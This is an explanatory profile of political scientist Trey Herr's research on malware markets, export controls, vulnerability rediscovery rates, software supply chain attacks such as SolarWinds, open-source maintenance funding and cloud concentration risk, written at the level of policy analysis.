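# Trey Herr on software, cloud and AI security

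## Who is Trey Herr, and how does he think the spread of malware can be limited?

Trey Herr is a political scientist who studies insecure software and what governments can do about it. He has written about malware and the trade in it, the suppliers and volunteers whose code ends up in other people's products, large cloud providers and, more recently, AI. Much of this work is co-authored.

Herr took a first degree in musical theatre and political science at Northwestern, then a doctorate at George Washington University. In 2017 he was a postdoctoral fellow at the Belfer Center, Harvard's centre for science and international affairs, and he has also been a fellow of the Hoover Institution at Stanford. At Microsoft, according to a biography from the conference Swiss Cyber Storm, he handled policy on cloud computing and supply chain risk. In July 2019 the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington,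 hired him from Microsoft to direct its Cyber Statecraft Initiative. DFRLab's profile *Trey Herr*, which lists his publications up to April 2024, gives his title as senior director. By early January 2026 the Atlantic Council's profile, also titled *Trey Herr*, listed him as a nonresident senior fellow and former senior director. He has also been an assistant professor at American University's School of International Service.

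The Atlantic Council's page *Cyber Statecraft Initiative* describes the Initiative as working where geopolitics, technology and security meet. Its staff publish reports, bring engineers together with policymakers, and run Cyber 9/12, a competition in which students respond to simulated cyber crises. In a February 2025 essay, Herr disclosed that large technology companies fund the Council's technology programs. This funding is relevant when reading his work, much of which is about large technology companies.

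### Taking malware apart

Suppose an office worker opens a picture that came by email. The program that displays pictures should check that the file is a picture, but its developers left out that check, so the program will run any code the file contains. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone make it do what its owner did not allow. An attacker who knows about the flaw prepares a file that passes for a picture but contains code. That file is an exploit, which is code or a technique that uses a vulnerability. The exploit might then run software that copies the worker's passwords and sends them abroad. That software is malware, which is software written to act against the interests of the owner of the system it runs on.

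A vulnerability can be a feature that works as its designers intended. Herr and Rosenzweig (2015), in *Cyber Weapons and Export Control*, give the example of the Love Letter virus of 2000. Windows was designed to hide the last part of familiar file names, so people who received a file ending in ".TXT.vbs" saw only ".TXT" and took the program for a text document.

In *PrEP*, an article from 2014, when he was a doctoral candidate, Herr proposed sorting malicious code by its parts. A propagation method, such as an email attachment, a compromised website or a USB stick, carries the code from attacker to target. One or more exploits get the target computer to accept and run the code. The payload then does what the attacker wanted, such as copying passwords or deleting files. In this scheme, malware always has all three parts, and a cyber weapon is malware whose payload destroys equipment or data.

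Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, illustrates how the parts work together. It spread first across local networks and then on USB sticks, because the computers that controlled the centrifuges had no connection to the internet. One of its exploits used a vulnerability in the Windows print service. An infected machine sent a specially formed print request to another computer on the network, which ran the code inside it. The network request was the propagation method, and the exploit made the print software run the code. The payload changed the speed of some centrifuges and opened and closed valves on others until the metal wore out, while another module fed normal readings to the control software so that the staff would notice nothing.

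Herr and Rosenzweig, a lawyer, wanted to use the scheme in law. International lawyers had tended to define a cyber weapon by the damage it did, but an official can't apply that definition when deciding whether a company may sell something that nobody has used yet. A definition by components can be applied before use, and it allows a different rule for each component. Herr and Rosenzweig tried this out on American export law, which has one list for dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) and another for munitions. They argued that propagation methods belonged on neither list, because a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, is closer to property than to merchandise, and building one is already a crime. They considered exploits dual-use, since the people whom companies hire to test their defences need them as much as thieves do. They considered destructive payloads munitions,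 because no security test requires destroying the client's machines.

They counted only destructive software as a weapon, which left out spyware. They cited the surveillance system of Hacking Team, an Italian vendor, and acknowledged that repressive governments use such software against dissidents, but concluded that only an "unreasonably expansive reading" of American export law could cover it. This keeps the category of weapon narrow enough to use, but the scheme has least to offer on the spyware trade, which was the main worry for most of the people then asking for controls.

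### The argument over export controls

Those people had already won a change in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement whose members coordinate the lists of arms and dual-use goods that need an export licence. Wassenaar has no power of enforcement, and each member puts the lists into its own law. In December 2013, its 41 members agreed on two new controls for "cybersecurity items" (Carnegie Endowment, 2016). One, which came out of British and French proposals, concerned "intrusion software". The term covers software that is designed to escape monitoring or defeat a computer's protections, and that also either extracts or alters data or makes a program run instructions from outside. The control applied to the products and technology for developing, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, but not to the software itself.

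Experts involved in the negotiations told contributors to Just Security, a law and policy site, that they took the extra step to curb the trade in large commercial surveillance systems without restricting the exploits that researchers use. Privacy advocates backed the change because they wanted to keep such systems from repressive regimes.

Herr (2017), in *Countering the Proliferation of Malware*, argued that the controls would fail anyway, for three reasons. Officials can seldom tell what a piece of software is for until someone uses it. Metasploit, a free collection of tools for testing security, serves both intruders and defenders because they need the same things. Even with a workable definition, a licence binds only companies and individuals under the jurisdiction of a member state, which leaves out criminal groups and more than a hundred countries. Where the controls do have an effect,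 they hinder defenders. Researchers pass fresh samples of malware to colleagues in other time zones so that somebody is always working on them, and a licence requirement at each border would stop that.

He also pointed to the restrictions that the United States and other countries placed on exports of encryption software from the 1980s to the mid-1990s. Encryption spread anyway, and the controls left behind deliberately weakened products that attackers later exploited. Two years earlier, he and Rosenzweig had rejected this comparison. They argued that encryption goes into all kinds of ordinary software, whereas exploits and payloads are tools built for a purpose, so restricting them does not affect a larger class of goods. Even then they doubted that export controls were the best instrument, but they saw some use in them, particularly with American defence contractors, who depend on federal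 money. By 2017 Herr had dropped most of this position. The earlier distinction still seems sound for payloads but is weaker for exploits, which he had himself classed as dual-use.

Wassenaar's members met part of his third objection within months. The United States had held off adopting the rule after researchers protested, and pressed for new wording. Grooten (2017), in *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement*, reported the outcome that December, and participants in the talks, writing in The Hill, described the new text as a clarification for vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. The controls are still in place, and SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, calls export controls and sanctions a "critical component" of attempts to regulate spyware. It counts five categories of surveillance tools added to the Wassenaar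 and EU lists since 2012. Herr's second objection is strong against controls on malware in general, since criminals do not apply for licences, but much weaker against controls on commercial spyware, because the sellers are often registered companies with governments for customers.

### Shortening the life of a vulnerability

Herr's alternative was to make malware more expensive. Much of it depends on vulnerabilities, which are worth money to an attacker only until potential victims install the developer's fix, called a patch. If researchers find and report vulnerabilities sooner, developers write patches faster, and users install them, fewer vulnerabilities remain usable at any moment and their price rises. Poorer groups might then give up on well-defended targets. Intelligence agencies could still pay, but might have to change tactics or run a higher risk of discovery. This approach doesn't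 require anyone to judge what a piece of software is for, and it affects criminals in every country.

He made ten recommendations to the American government, covering the four stages of that cycle. For discovery, he wanted the government to add money to bug bounties (the rewards that companies pay for reported vulnerabilities) when a researcher discloses a whole class of vulnerabilities. He also wanted a public bounty for abandoned software and for core internet code such as the encryption library OpenSSL, and tax relief on bounty payments. For disclosure, he wanted good-faith research exempted from two laws that companies can use against people who report problems to them: the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which penalises getting around copy protection, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which penalises unauthorised access to computers.

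The other five concern patches. Federal buyers should favour vendors that fix vulnerabilities quickly and well. Grants of up to $1 million should help bring new defensive techniques into real products. Agencies should publish how long dependent vendors take to confirm that someone else's patch does not break their own software, since customers often cannot install the patch before then. The standards institute NIST should set benchmarks for how promptly organisations install patches, and the securities regulator should have companies disclose their record.

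The last two may matter most. Herr cites a 2015 Verizon report in which 99.9% of the vulnerabilities seen in use had been known for more than a year, and most of them had a patch available. If that figure is right, finding new vulnerabilities faster does little while old ones stay unpatched, and Herr says that improving any single stage is not enough. In *Governing Proliferation in Cybersecurity*, Herr (2017) reached a similar conclusion by comparing Wassenaar with the Proliferation Security Initiative, a scheme against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. He found the Initiative a poor model for malware and favoured legal protection for researchers and a smaller supply of vulnerabilities.

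He concedes that his plan would not stop the sale of surveillance software, though it would make the phones it targets harder to break into. A more serious problem is that the plan assumes vulnerabilities are fairly scarce. If a large program has a few hundred serious ones, each repair leaves attackers with fewer to use, but if the number is practically endless, they will simply find others. Scholars disagree about which is the case. One indirect clue is how often two people searching separately find the same vulnerability. If they often do, the number they could find is probably not very large.

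### How often do two people find the same vulnerability?

Herr measured this with the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, then a Harvard undergraduate. They were more interested in secrecy than in scarcity. When American agencies learn of a vulnerability, they go through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which officials decide whether to tell the developer or keep it secret and use it for spying or police work. Keeping it secret is safer if nobody else is likely to find the same vulnerability.

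Herr and Schneier (2017), in *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*, reported that independent parties had found 15% to 20% of a set of more than 4,300 vulnerabilities at least twice within a year. They added that rediscovery of vulnerabilities that the US government kept secret might account for up to a third of all zero-days (vulnerabilities that attackers use before the developer knows of them) detected in use each year. Six days later, in *What You See Is What You Get* (2017), they admitted two mistakes. They had trusted the "duplicate" labels in the database for Google's Chrome browser, where many duplicates came from Google's own automated testing system or from one person reporting twice. They had also presented the claim about government secrets as a finding when it was a thought experiment.

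Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) published the corrected study, *Taking Stock*, that October. They checked the Chrome duplicates by hand and counted a rediscovery only when two different parties had reported the same vulnerability. They used only reports of high or critical severity, except for OpenSSL, where they also included medium severity. The rediscovery rate is the share of vulnerabilities reported by at least two different parties.

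| Software | Years | Vulnerabilities | Found again | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android (phone system) | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox (browser) | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report.

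The method probably undercounts repeat discoveries. Once a patch is public, people have little reason to report the same problem again, and some projects never record a second finder. OpenSSL's records credit one discoverer for Heartbleed, a notorious 2014 vulnerability, although two teams found it within days of each other. Other factors inflate the count. Bounty hunters sometimes submit one find under several names, and researchers who watch each other's work are not fully independent.

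In the same year, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found a much lower rate of 5.8% in a year and under 1% within 90 days. A private research group gave them 207 vulnerabilities spanning 14 years, which they thought resembled a sophisticated state's arsenal, and they measured how often one of these became public. Herr and colleagues instead counted any two parties who reported the same vulnerability to a developer, whatever their skill. Herr's team objected that only about 127 of RAND's cases had usable dates and that outsiders could not check the data.

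The difference matters to an official deciding whether to keep a vulnerability secret. If a government keeps 100 vulnerabilities secret for a year, others will find about 6 of them at RAND's rate, about 13 at the pooled rate in *Taking Stock*, and about 22 at the rate for Android. The two studies differ even more over short periods. By RAND's numbers, an agency could use a vulnerability for three months and then report it with almost no risk to the public. Herr and colleagues put rediscovery within three months at 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android, so most of the danger would have come before the agency reported the vulnerability.

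When the first version came out, Herr told CyberScoop that a rate so high meant agencies should keep fewer vulnerabilities or face closer scrutiny over those they kept. In the revised paper, which is more careful, he and his two co-authors declined to say how their rates would apply to the government's stock, but they still wanted officials to rethink the rules on disclosure. Nobody outside government knows what that stock looks like. RAND's figure is probably a better guide to it, though based on thin data, because agencies look for vulnerabilities that others would struggle to find. A secret vulnerability can also get out without being rediscovered. The WannaCry worm of 2017 relied on one that had leaked from the National Security Agency's collection. Both studies also predate AI tools that find vulnerabilities.

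### From the code to the companies that sell it

While Herr was its director, the Initiative shifted its focus from malware to the businesses behind it. In 2021 the Atlantic Council published a report on "access-as-a-service" firms, which sell ways into other people's data or systems, mostly to states that could not build their own. The report divided what these firms sell into five categories: vulnerability research and exploitation, payload development, technical command and control, operational management, and training and support. Herr's 2014 scheme covers the first two. The last two are not code, but a customer without skilled staff may need them as much as the exploit. One of the report's three case studies was NSO Group, the Israeli spyware company. Another Council study, *Surveillance Technology at the Fair*, examined which firms market interception and intrusion tools at arms fairs,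 and which of them market these tools there to adversaries of the United States and NATO.

Herr co-wrote *Markets Matter*, an April 2024 paper, with Jen Roberts, Emma Taylor and Nitansha Bansal. It is about the Intellexa Consortium, a "complex web of holding companies and vendors", according to the summary on DFRLab's site. If a government sanctions one such company, the business may carry on through another. Later in 2024 the Initiative published *Mythical Beasts*, a map of spyware vendors across the whole market.

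His colleagues have continued the series without him. In September 2025 Sarah Graham, Roberts and Bansal updated the map with a year's changes in the market. In March 2026 Roberts, Graham and Lyla Renwick-Archibold turned to the brokers and resellers between vendors and customers. The Atlantic Council says existing policy does not address the opacity of these intermediaries. That opacity matters to the older dispute about licences because a licensing officer has to know who the end user is, and a sale through two resellers can hide that even when the spyware is plainly on the control list.

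## Why does Herr think attacks on software suppliers do so much damage, and what should government do?

Herr's 2017 plan to make malware expensive depended on people installing patches promptly. In autumn 2019, his team at the Atlantic Council began collecting cases in which doing so had harmed people. These were software supply chain attacks, which reach victims through software or updates from a supplier they trust.

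An ordinary software update goes through several steps before it reaches a customer. Programmers write new code and combine it with components that other people wrote. A build server, the machine that assembles source code into a finished program, produces the new version. The company then signs it by reducing the program to a short string of characters, called a hash, and encrypting the hash with a private key that only the company holds. The customer's computer decrypts the hash with the matching public key, computes its own hash of the program it received, and accepts the update if the two hashes are the same.

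A valid signature shows that the program came from whoever holds the key and that nobody changed it after signing, but not that it was harmless when the company signed it. An attacker who inserts malicious code before signing, or who steals the key, gets a valid signature, and every customer's computer accepts the code as genuine. One break-in at the supplier therefore replaces thousands of separate ones. Updates also often have permission to change system files, which usually gives the attacker more control than a stolen password would.

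An attack on a software supplier can also hit people the attacker didn't mean to target. In January 2014, a routine update to GOM Player, a free video player, gave intruders access to a computer in the control room of Japan's Monju nuclear reactor. They could reach more than 40,000 internal emails, though they had probably not been targeting a reactor.

### Ten years of cases

The Monju case comes from the Atlantic Council's *Breaking Trust*, which Herr published in July 2020 with June Lee, William Loomis and Stewart Scott. They searched news articles, company reports and researchers' write-ups by hand and found 115 incidents over ten years. Some were attacks, in which someone altered code at one point in the supply chain to reach a target further along. The rest were disclosures of vulnerabilities that would have let an attacker do this. For each incident, the team recorded the date, the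 code affected and its owner, how the attacker could change the code, and how the changed code reached its victims.

They attributed 27 of the attacks to states, most often China and Russia. State attackers favoured hijacked updates, and eight of China's eleven attacks spread that way. In one of them, intruders broke into the company that made CCleaner, a computer clean-up tool, and sent a signed but malicious version to more than two million machines. They then targeted systems at nearly two dozen technology companies with a second, stealthier piece of malware.

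Attackers stole keys, tricked the firms that issue certificates (the documents that tie a key to a company's name), or bought certificates on underground markets for as little as $1,600. They rarely broke the cryptography behind the signatures. Herr and his co-authors concluded that suppliers could prevent much of this by guarding their build servers and developer accounts as carefully as a well-run company guards the rest of its network.

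Attacks on open-source software, whose code anyone may read, use and change, were cruder, and criminals carried out most of them. In February 2020 two accounts uploaded more than 700 malicious packages to the public library for the Ruby programming language, with names similar to those of popular packages. Developers who mistyped or misread a name downloaded them more than 100,000 times, and the malware redirected Bitcoin payments to the attackers. Most attacks through app stores were also criminal. The team counted four successful ones against Apple's store and more than a dozen against Google Play and other distributors.

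The damage was very uneven, and the case for treating these attacks as a national security problem rests mainly on the hijacked updates. The dataset can't show how common such attacks are, because it leaves out attacks that victims and governments kept quiet and underrepresents countries that security companies watch less closely. It also contains no ordinary break-ins for comparison. The four authors acknowledge in a note that they draw no conclusions about frequency, but they later write that the attacks became "more common and effective" over the decade. The claim that they became more common goes beyond their evidence. The team kept adding cases, and in a talk also titled *Breaking Trust*, Herr, Loomis and colleagues (2021) counted 117 attacks and 44 disclosures by October 2021, including at least 32 attacks by states.

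The first six of the 17 recommendations in *Breaking Trust* aimed to make basic precautions easy for every developer. Herr and his co-authors thought this would do more good than perfecting the security of a few products. They wanted NIST to create a "life cycle security overlay", a selection from its long catalogue of security measures that would cover how companies write, sign, distribute and update software. The other eleven recommendations concerned open-source code and wider threats to trust in software. Herr's team wanted Congress to give at least $25 million a year to CISA, the agency that helps defend federal civilian networks, for grants to open-source projects. They also wanted American and British intelligence agencies to disclose more of the vulnerabilities that let an attacker forge signatures, because a leaked or rediscovered one would undermine the channel that delivers patches.

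The most aggressive proposal was for Congress to let victims sue the operators of large code repositories and app stores, such as GitHub, if malicious code got through because the operator had neglected baseline security practices. It would cap damages at $100,000 per instance.

### Sunburst

Five months later, an incident made software supply chains a political subject. In his first reaction, carried by Global Security Mag, Herr ranked it among the most significant cybersecurity incidents ever to affect the federal government. By March 2021, *Broken Trust* (Herr, Loomis and colleagues, 2021) had pieced together what was then publicly known about it.

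Sometime in 2019 intruders entered the network of SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software helps administrators run large computer networks. American agencies called the operation "likely Russian in origin". The intruders planted a program on the company's build system that inserted a backdoor, later named Sunburst, into Orion while SolarWinds was assembling it. SolarWinds signed the software without noticing the backdoor and sent it out as an update, which reached more than 18,000 organisations between February and June 2020. Herr's team compared this to hiding a bomb inside a motorcycle's engine before the sale, rather than the cruder method of bolting on a sidecar with a bomb in it.

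The intruders used the Sunburst backdoor in only a small fraction of those organisations. There they downloaded more malware in stages, and kept the later stages separate from Sunburst so that finding them would not lead a defender to it.

The intruders wanted email, much of which was in Microsoft's cloud. To open a mailbox there, a user presents a digital pass that shows who they are and what they may see. In many organisations, an on-site server signs these passes. In some cases the intruders stole the signing key and made their own passes, a technique security researchers had described in 2017, so neither a changed password nor a second login step kept them out. In other cases they added their own credentials to applications that already had permission to read everybody's mail. The systems accepted these passes and credentials because they looked valid, as had happened with the Orion update.

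The campaign reached more than a hundred organisations, including the Departments of Homeland Security and the Treasury. According to CISA, the attackers compromised up to 30% of the victims without using SolarWinds software. For that reason, Herr and his co-authors use "Sunburst" for the whole campaign and treat Microsoft's identity services as at least as important to the campaign as Orion. Better protection for updates alone would therefore not have stopped it.

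They compared it with seven earlier operations, including CCleaner, and found little new in the supply chain part. They blamed American strategy more than the attackers' skill. Federal agencies had many overlapping security requirements, met few of them fully, and did not know which products would do the most harm if they failed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found that only five of 23 civilian agencies had even partly set up an agency-wide process for assessing supply chain risk.

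Herr and colleagues proposed concentrating on "linchpin" software. According to the Atlantic Council's *Nather in CSO* (2021), they define this as widely used programs that have extensive permissions and that other security programs or critical resources depend on. Orion and the big cloud providers' identity services fit this definition. One agency for the civilian government and one for the military would rank products by "blast radius", the harm across all their networks if an attacker took control of the product. A few dozen products at the top would face unannounced break-in tests and might have to use reproducible builds, which let an outsider check that a finished program matches its source code. CISA would pay for the inspections, and vendors would pay for any changes.

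The idea is sensible, but it's easier to apply in hindsight. Few people outside IT departments had heard of Orion before December 2020, and Herr's team concede that the same software may be high-risk in one organisation and not in another. A ranking would therefore require an up-to-date inventory of what each agency runs and with what permissions. CISA already had a program for collecting that information, but Herr's team judged it insufficient as it stood.

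### What Herr asked of Congress and NIST

On May 25, 2021, Herr testified before two subcommittees of the House Committee on Science, Space and Technology. The other witnesses were Matthew Scholl of NIST, Katie Moussouris of the security company Luta Security, and Vijay D'Souza of the Government Accountability Office. Earlier that month, President Biden had signed an executive order requiring new guidelines on supply chain security, so a main practical question at the hearing was what NIST should put in them.

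In his written statement for *SolarWinds and Beyond*, Herr (2021) proposed the life cycle overlay for the third time in ten months. He argued that existing guidance focused on how developers write software, while dozens of known attacks had exploited poorly protected certificates, update servers and other tools for delivering it. He added that an overlay would be quicker to produce than a new standard.

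Herr's main complaint was that too many security rules reach developers as PDFs and spreadsheets, leaving each developer to work out how to apply them. A project may release several versions in one day, and nobody can check each of them against a document by hand. Herr wanted NIST to publish its guidance as software that plugs into the tools developers already use. He cited Dependabot, GitHub's tool for flagging vulnerable open-source components as developers add them to their code. He also asked for more money and staff for NIST, which it would need to do this work.

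He also proposed that NIST work out which security measures apply to which kinds of software, including the main cloud services, and that CISA tell each agency what settings to use. NIST would also adapt its guidance to the small budgets and staffs of organisations below what the security executive Wendy Nather calls the cyber poverty line. These organisations want to protect themselves but lack the means.

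Some practitioners thought NIST was the wrong place to start. *Broken Trust* includes anonymous comments from people who saw its recommendations before publication. One commenter, from a security vendor, called NIST's guidance "unimplementable" and said that even a massive budget would not be enough to keep up with it. The commenter also wanted more automation, which is close to Herr's remedy. The disagreement is over whether an agency that writes standards can also become a good producer of software, and Herr offers little evidence in his statement that it can.

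Herr was more careful about the data when he testified to Congress than he and his co-authors had been in 2020. He said reports of attacks on open-source libraries had become more frequent, but that this might reflect better reporting and needed further study.

### Open-source code as infrastructure

Sunburst had little to do with open-source code, but in December 2021 a vulnerability called log4shell was found in log4j, a free, open-source component that programs use to record what they do. Many companies didn't know their software contained log4j. About 60% of its uses were indirect, meaning that a program contained another component that relied on it. Three months later, one security company found that 30% of installations still lacked the patch.

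In *Avoiding the Success Trap*, a report that Herr co-wrote, Scott, Brackett and colleagues (2023) argue that the trouble with open-source software is that nearly everybody uses it and few pay for its upkeep. They cite a survey of commercial software in which 97% of codebases contained some open-source code. They saw no reason to consider such code less secure than other code, and thought Washington was asking the wrong question when it responded, as it usually did, by asking what was wrong with it. The code is free however much it is worth to its users, so the market has no ordinary way of sending money back to the people who maintain it. Governments already deal with this problem in physical infrastructure, and the report borrows ideas from three kinds of infrastructure.

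One of the report's comparisons is between open-source code and water. Nobody expects a stream to be safe to drink from, so whoever uses the water has to treat it for their purpose. Open-source licences offer code "as is", without a warranty, so a company that builds a product on it should check the code itself. The largest users should also do the most to keep the source healthy. The report takes as its legal model two Nevada laws from 2017, one of which requires water suppliers to draw up conservation plans. Large users of open-source code could draw up similar plans for supporting the projects they rely on.

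The report compares hidden risk in software to hidden risk in capital markets before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks held securities without understanding the mortgages underneath them. A software company may know as little about what is inside the components it uses. After the crisis, Congress created a council to look for risks to the financial system as a whole, and the report proposes a counterpart within CISA, an Office of Digital Systemic Risk Management. The office would identify the most relied-upon software packages and direct help to them, without imposing rules on their developers.

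The comparison with roads and bridges comes from the researcher Nadia Eghbal, who made it in 2016. Bridges need steady maintenance, and money that arrives after a collapse comes too late. Code doesn't wear out like asphalt, as the report acknowledges, but it has to be updated as the programs around it change. The United States pays for highways partly through a trust fund financed by fuel taxes. Scott, Brackett, Herr and Maia Hamin propose an "OSS Trust" that would grow into the hundreds of millions of dollars. They would finance it from regular appropriations and a small share of corporate taxes rather than a tax on use, since there is no reason to discourage the use of open-source code. A smaller fund, in the millions or tens of millions, would deal with urgent problems, and companies could "adopt" neglected packages.

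Volunteers had reason to be nervous, because public money tends to come with paperwork, and a government that regards a hobby project as critical infrastructure may impose duties on its author. One respondent to the team's anonymous survey feared that the law would demand bug-free code and hold individual contributors responsible, which would drive them away. Another described a widely used project with known critical vulnerabilities, whose only maintainer said that a fix depended on having spare time.

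The report responds to the objection by putting the obligations on users. Most of the money would go through foundations that already know the projects, and volunteers would stay protected from liability. Federal buyers would count a vendor's support for open-source projects in its favour, without requiring it. This is a reasonable answer on duties but a weaker one on money. The report began with the problem that companies can leave contributing to their competitors. They still can if contributing remains optional, and only the tax-funded part of the OSS Trust avoids this.

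The survey gives the plan modest support. About 65% of respondents thought a government role was necessary and 70% wanted direct public funding, but only 46 of more than 2,000 eligible people replied. The team recruited respondents partly through the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body that also helped fund the project.

Herr's position on liability seems to have changed. In 2020 he and his co-authors wanted victims to be able to sue code repositories. The 2023 report recommends that those same platforms offer security tools to the projects they host, but states that this is not a call to make them responsible for the safety of all that code. *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate*, a 2024 paper by Hamin, Brackett and Herr, covers the choices legislators would face in writing a liability law.

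### The backlog in 2026

By 2026 AI had made vulnerabilities much easier to find, and the shortage of people to fix them became more obvious. Sara Ann Brackett discussed the problem in *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (Atlantic Council, June 16, 2026), which she wrote without Herr. Anthropic had used one of its models to scan more than a thousand open-source projects and estimated that 6,202 of its 23,019 findings were high or critical severity. The company had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 projects, and developers had patched 97 of those vulnerabilities.

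That is about 6%. The figure is low partly because the reports were recent, and developers customarily have 90 days to fix a vulnerability before its details become public. But the lead developer of curl, a free tool for transferring data that runs in cars, phones and game consoles, said that security reports had doubled in a year. Somebody has to read each one and decide whether it describes a real danger. The backlog supports Herr's 2017 warning that speeding up one stage of the cycle from discovery to patch would not be enough.

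AI can also help with the later stages. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026) says AI tools are good enough to help overstretched maintainers with development, security analysis and planning fixes, but not to solve all their problems. Maintainers need money to run these tools. *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), from CNCF, a foundation that hosts open-source projects for cloud computing, asks companies to pay for computing time and for professionals to sort through reports, and to give expert employees time to work on fixes.

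Brackett argues that the AI companies sending the reports should carry much of this load. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from seven companies and company units, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, to help maintainers deal with the influx. Brackett calls this a genuine start. The sum is half of what *Breaking Trust* recommended that Congress spend every year, before AI had added to the work. Brackett also wants the companies to publish more about their experiments, such as what a discovery costs and which kinds of project do worst, without exposing unpatched code. Anthropic had revealed the details of only 27 of the 1,611 entries on its public list. She also asks the companies not to test on open-source projects just for the sake of testing, and to have outside security firms verify findings before a maintainer has to read them.

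Finding more vulnerabilities would do little to stop some of the attacks she describes. Shai-Hulud in September 2025 and Miasma in June 2026 were malicious packages that copied themselves through the public libraries from which developers download code. They targeted maintainers' accounts and the systems for releasing updates, much like the attacks Herr's team had catalogued six years earlier. AI companies are exposed to such attacks too. In April 2026 an attack on a package called Axios, linked to North Korea, affected a developer tool at OpenAI and could have let the attackers misuse the certificate used to verify that the company's Mac software is genuine.

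## What risks does Herr see in relying on a few cloud providers?

Cloud computing is the metered, on-demand use of computers that a provider owns and runs. An organisation that moves its systems to the cloud hands the provider much of the patching and guarding that Herr wanted organisations to do better. *Dude, Where's My Cloud?* (Handler, Liu and Herr, 2020), a guide for policymakers, lists Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Alibaba as the four hyperscalers, the very large providers that dominate the market.

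Renting is often cheaper than owning because the provider keeps each machine busy with many customers' work. A program called a hypervisor divides one physical computer into several virtual ones, so each customer seems to have its own machine. A vulnerability in the hypervisor could let one customer reach another's data.

Customers can rent cloud services at three levels. Infrastructure as a service provides storage, processing power and network capacity, which customers mostly set up and maintain themselves. Platform as a service offers ready-made components, such as a translation tool, that developers build into their own products. Software as a service is a finished program, such as email. With a more finished product, the provider does more of the work and the customer can change less.

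Handler and colleagues imagine a lawyer who writes a memo in Google Docs with coworkers abroad, then sets up a survey page on Microsoft's cloud and rents a service to translate the answers. The lawyer does all this without buying a server or writing code. The providers protect the buildings, keep the software secure and investigate intruders. But the lawyer still has to guard the passwords and configure the survey page properly, because a wrong setting could let anyone read the answers despite the provider's protections. The industry calls this division of work "shared responsibility".

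### Four beliefs that Herr disputes

In August 2020 the Atlantic Council published Herr's paper *Four myths about the cloud*, with support from the Polish bank PKO Bank Polski. He argued that politics increasingly decides where cloud providers build and what they offer, and that four common beliefs hide this.

Herr separates cloud data into three kinds: user data (the emails and files that customers store), derived data (what a provider learns from how people use them) and system data (what it learns about its own machines, such as how hot a server runs). Many governments require companies to keep data inside the country, a policy known as data localisation. These rules often cover user data, although their stated aim is to stop abuses in advertising, which runs mostly on derived data. They rarely exempt system data, which is the hardest to tie to one place. Vietnam's 2018 law appeared to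 cover all three kinds.

Herr also thought localisation could weaken security, because a provider that combines records from all its customers can spot attacks that a single company would miss. In a "password spray", for example, an attacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts, so each company sees only a failed login or two. He wanted the EU's cybersecurity agency to make it easier for regulated industries to use the cloud. He also wanted the White House to appoint a chief technologist to the Federal Trade Commission to lead work on the legal status of machine learning models and their data.

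He also argued that the cloud poses supply chain risks. Supply chain policy at the time concentrated on 5G phone networks, which hardly anyone used yet, while intelligence agencies, banks and nearly every Fortune 500 company were already in the cloud. Providers buy hundreds of thousands of servers a year, so a flaw in one chip can affect millions of users. One broker was offering up to $500,000 for a way to break out of a hypervisor. Herr wanted American and European agencies to agree on supply chain standards with the providers within a year, and large customers to demand incident reports and vendor lists in their contracts.

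Democracies also distort the public cloud, the worldwide pool of machines that all customers share, contrary to the third belief, that only authoritarian states do. China and Russia require local hosting, but France and Germany restrict where some data may go, and the United States, Britain and Australia have all demanded separate facilities for government work. Herr found little evidence that physical isolation makes data safer. It raises costs, because the cloud's savings come from sharing machines, and it can leave a country tied to whichever provider agreed to build there. He advised smaller countries to bargain together, for instance through the Three Seas Initiative, a group of central and eastern European states.

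The last belief Herr disputed is that providers do not influence the shape of the internet. His best evidence is the case of Signal, a messaging app that several governments in the Middle East tried to block. Signal disguised its traffic as traffic to Google, so censors could not block it without blocking Google too. Google stopped this in 2018, and when Signal tried the same method with Amazon, Amazon threatened to remove it from its cloud. Herr, who had left Microsoft the year before he wrote this, noted that Microsoft kept quiet throughout. He proposed an ombudsman at each large provider and public assessments of technical changes that affect tools for evading censorship.

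This last case is in tension with his complaint about democratic governments. If two companies can settle such a matter with so little outside scrutiny, a government that depends on them has some reason to want infrastructure under its own law. Herr's remedy was more openness from the providers, much of which depended on their goodwill.

### Failing together

In *Critical Infrastructure and the Cloud*, a DFRLab report from July 2023, Tianjiu Zuo, Justin Sherman, Maia Hamin and Stewart Scott examine what happens when a provider fails. The report covers healthcare, transport, energy, defence and finance. Herr gave feedback on it but is not an author. The four accept that cloud systems may well be safer than the ones they replace, but they are concerned about two features that the older systems had to a much smaller degree.

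They call one of these compounded dependence, the risk that many organisations relying on the same few systems could fail together. A provider uses the same login system, hypervisor and software for assigning work to machines for all its customers. In December 2020, an error in allocating storage to the service that checks Google users' identities made Gmail, YouTube and Google Drive inaccessible worldwide for about 45 minutes. A few weeks earlier, Amazon had added capacity to Kinesis, a service that takes in data, and overloaded the operating system on the Kinesis servers. The problem spread to Amazon's monitoring and login services, and the company struggled to post updates because its status page relied on the same login service.

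Using two providers is only a partial defence, since both may run on the same components. Meltdown and Spectre, two vulnerabilities found mainly in Intel processors, threatened the separation between customers at most of the big providers at once.

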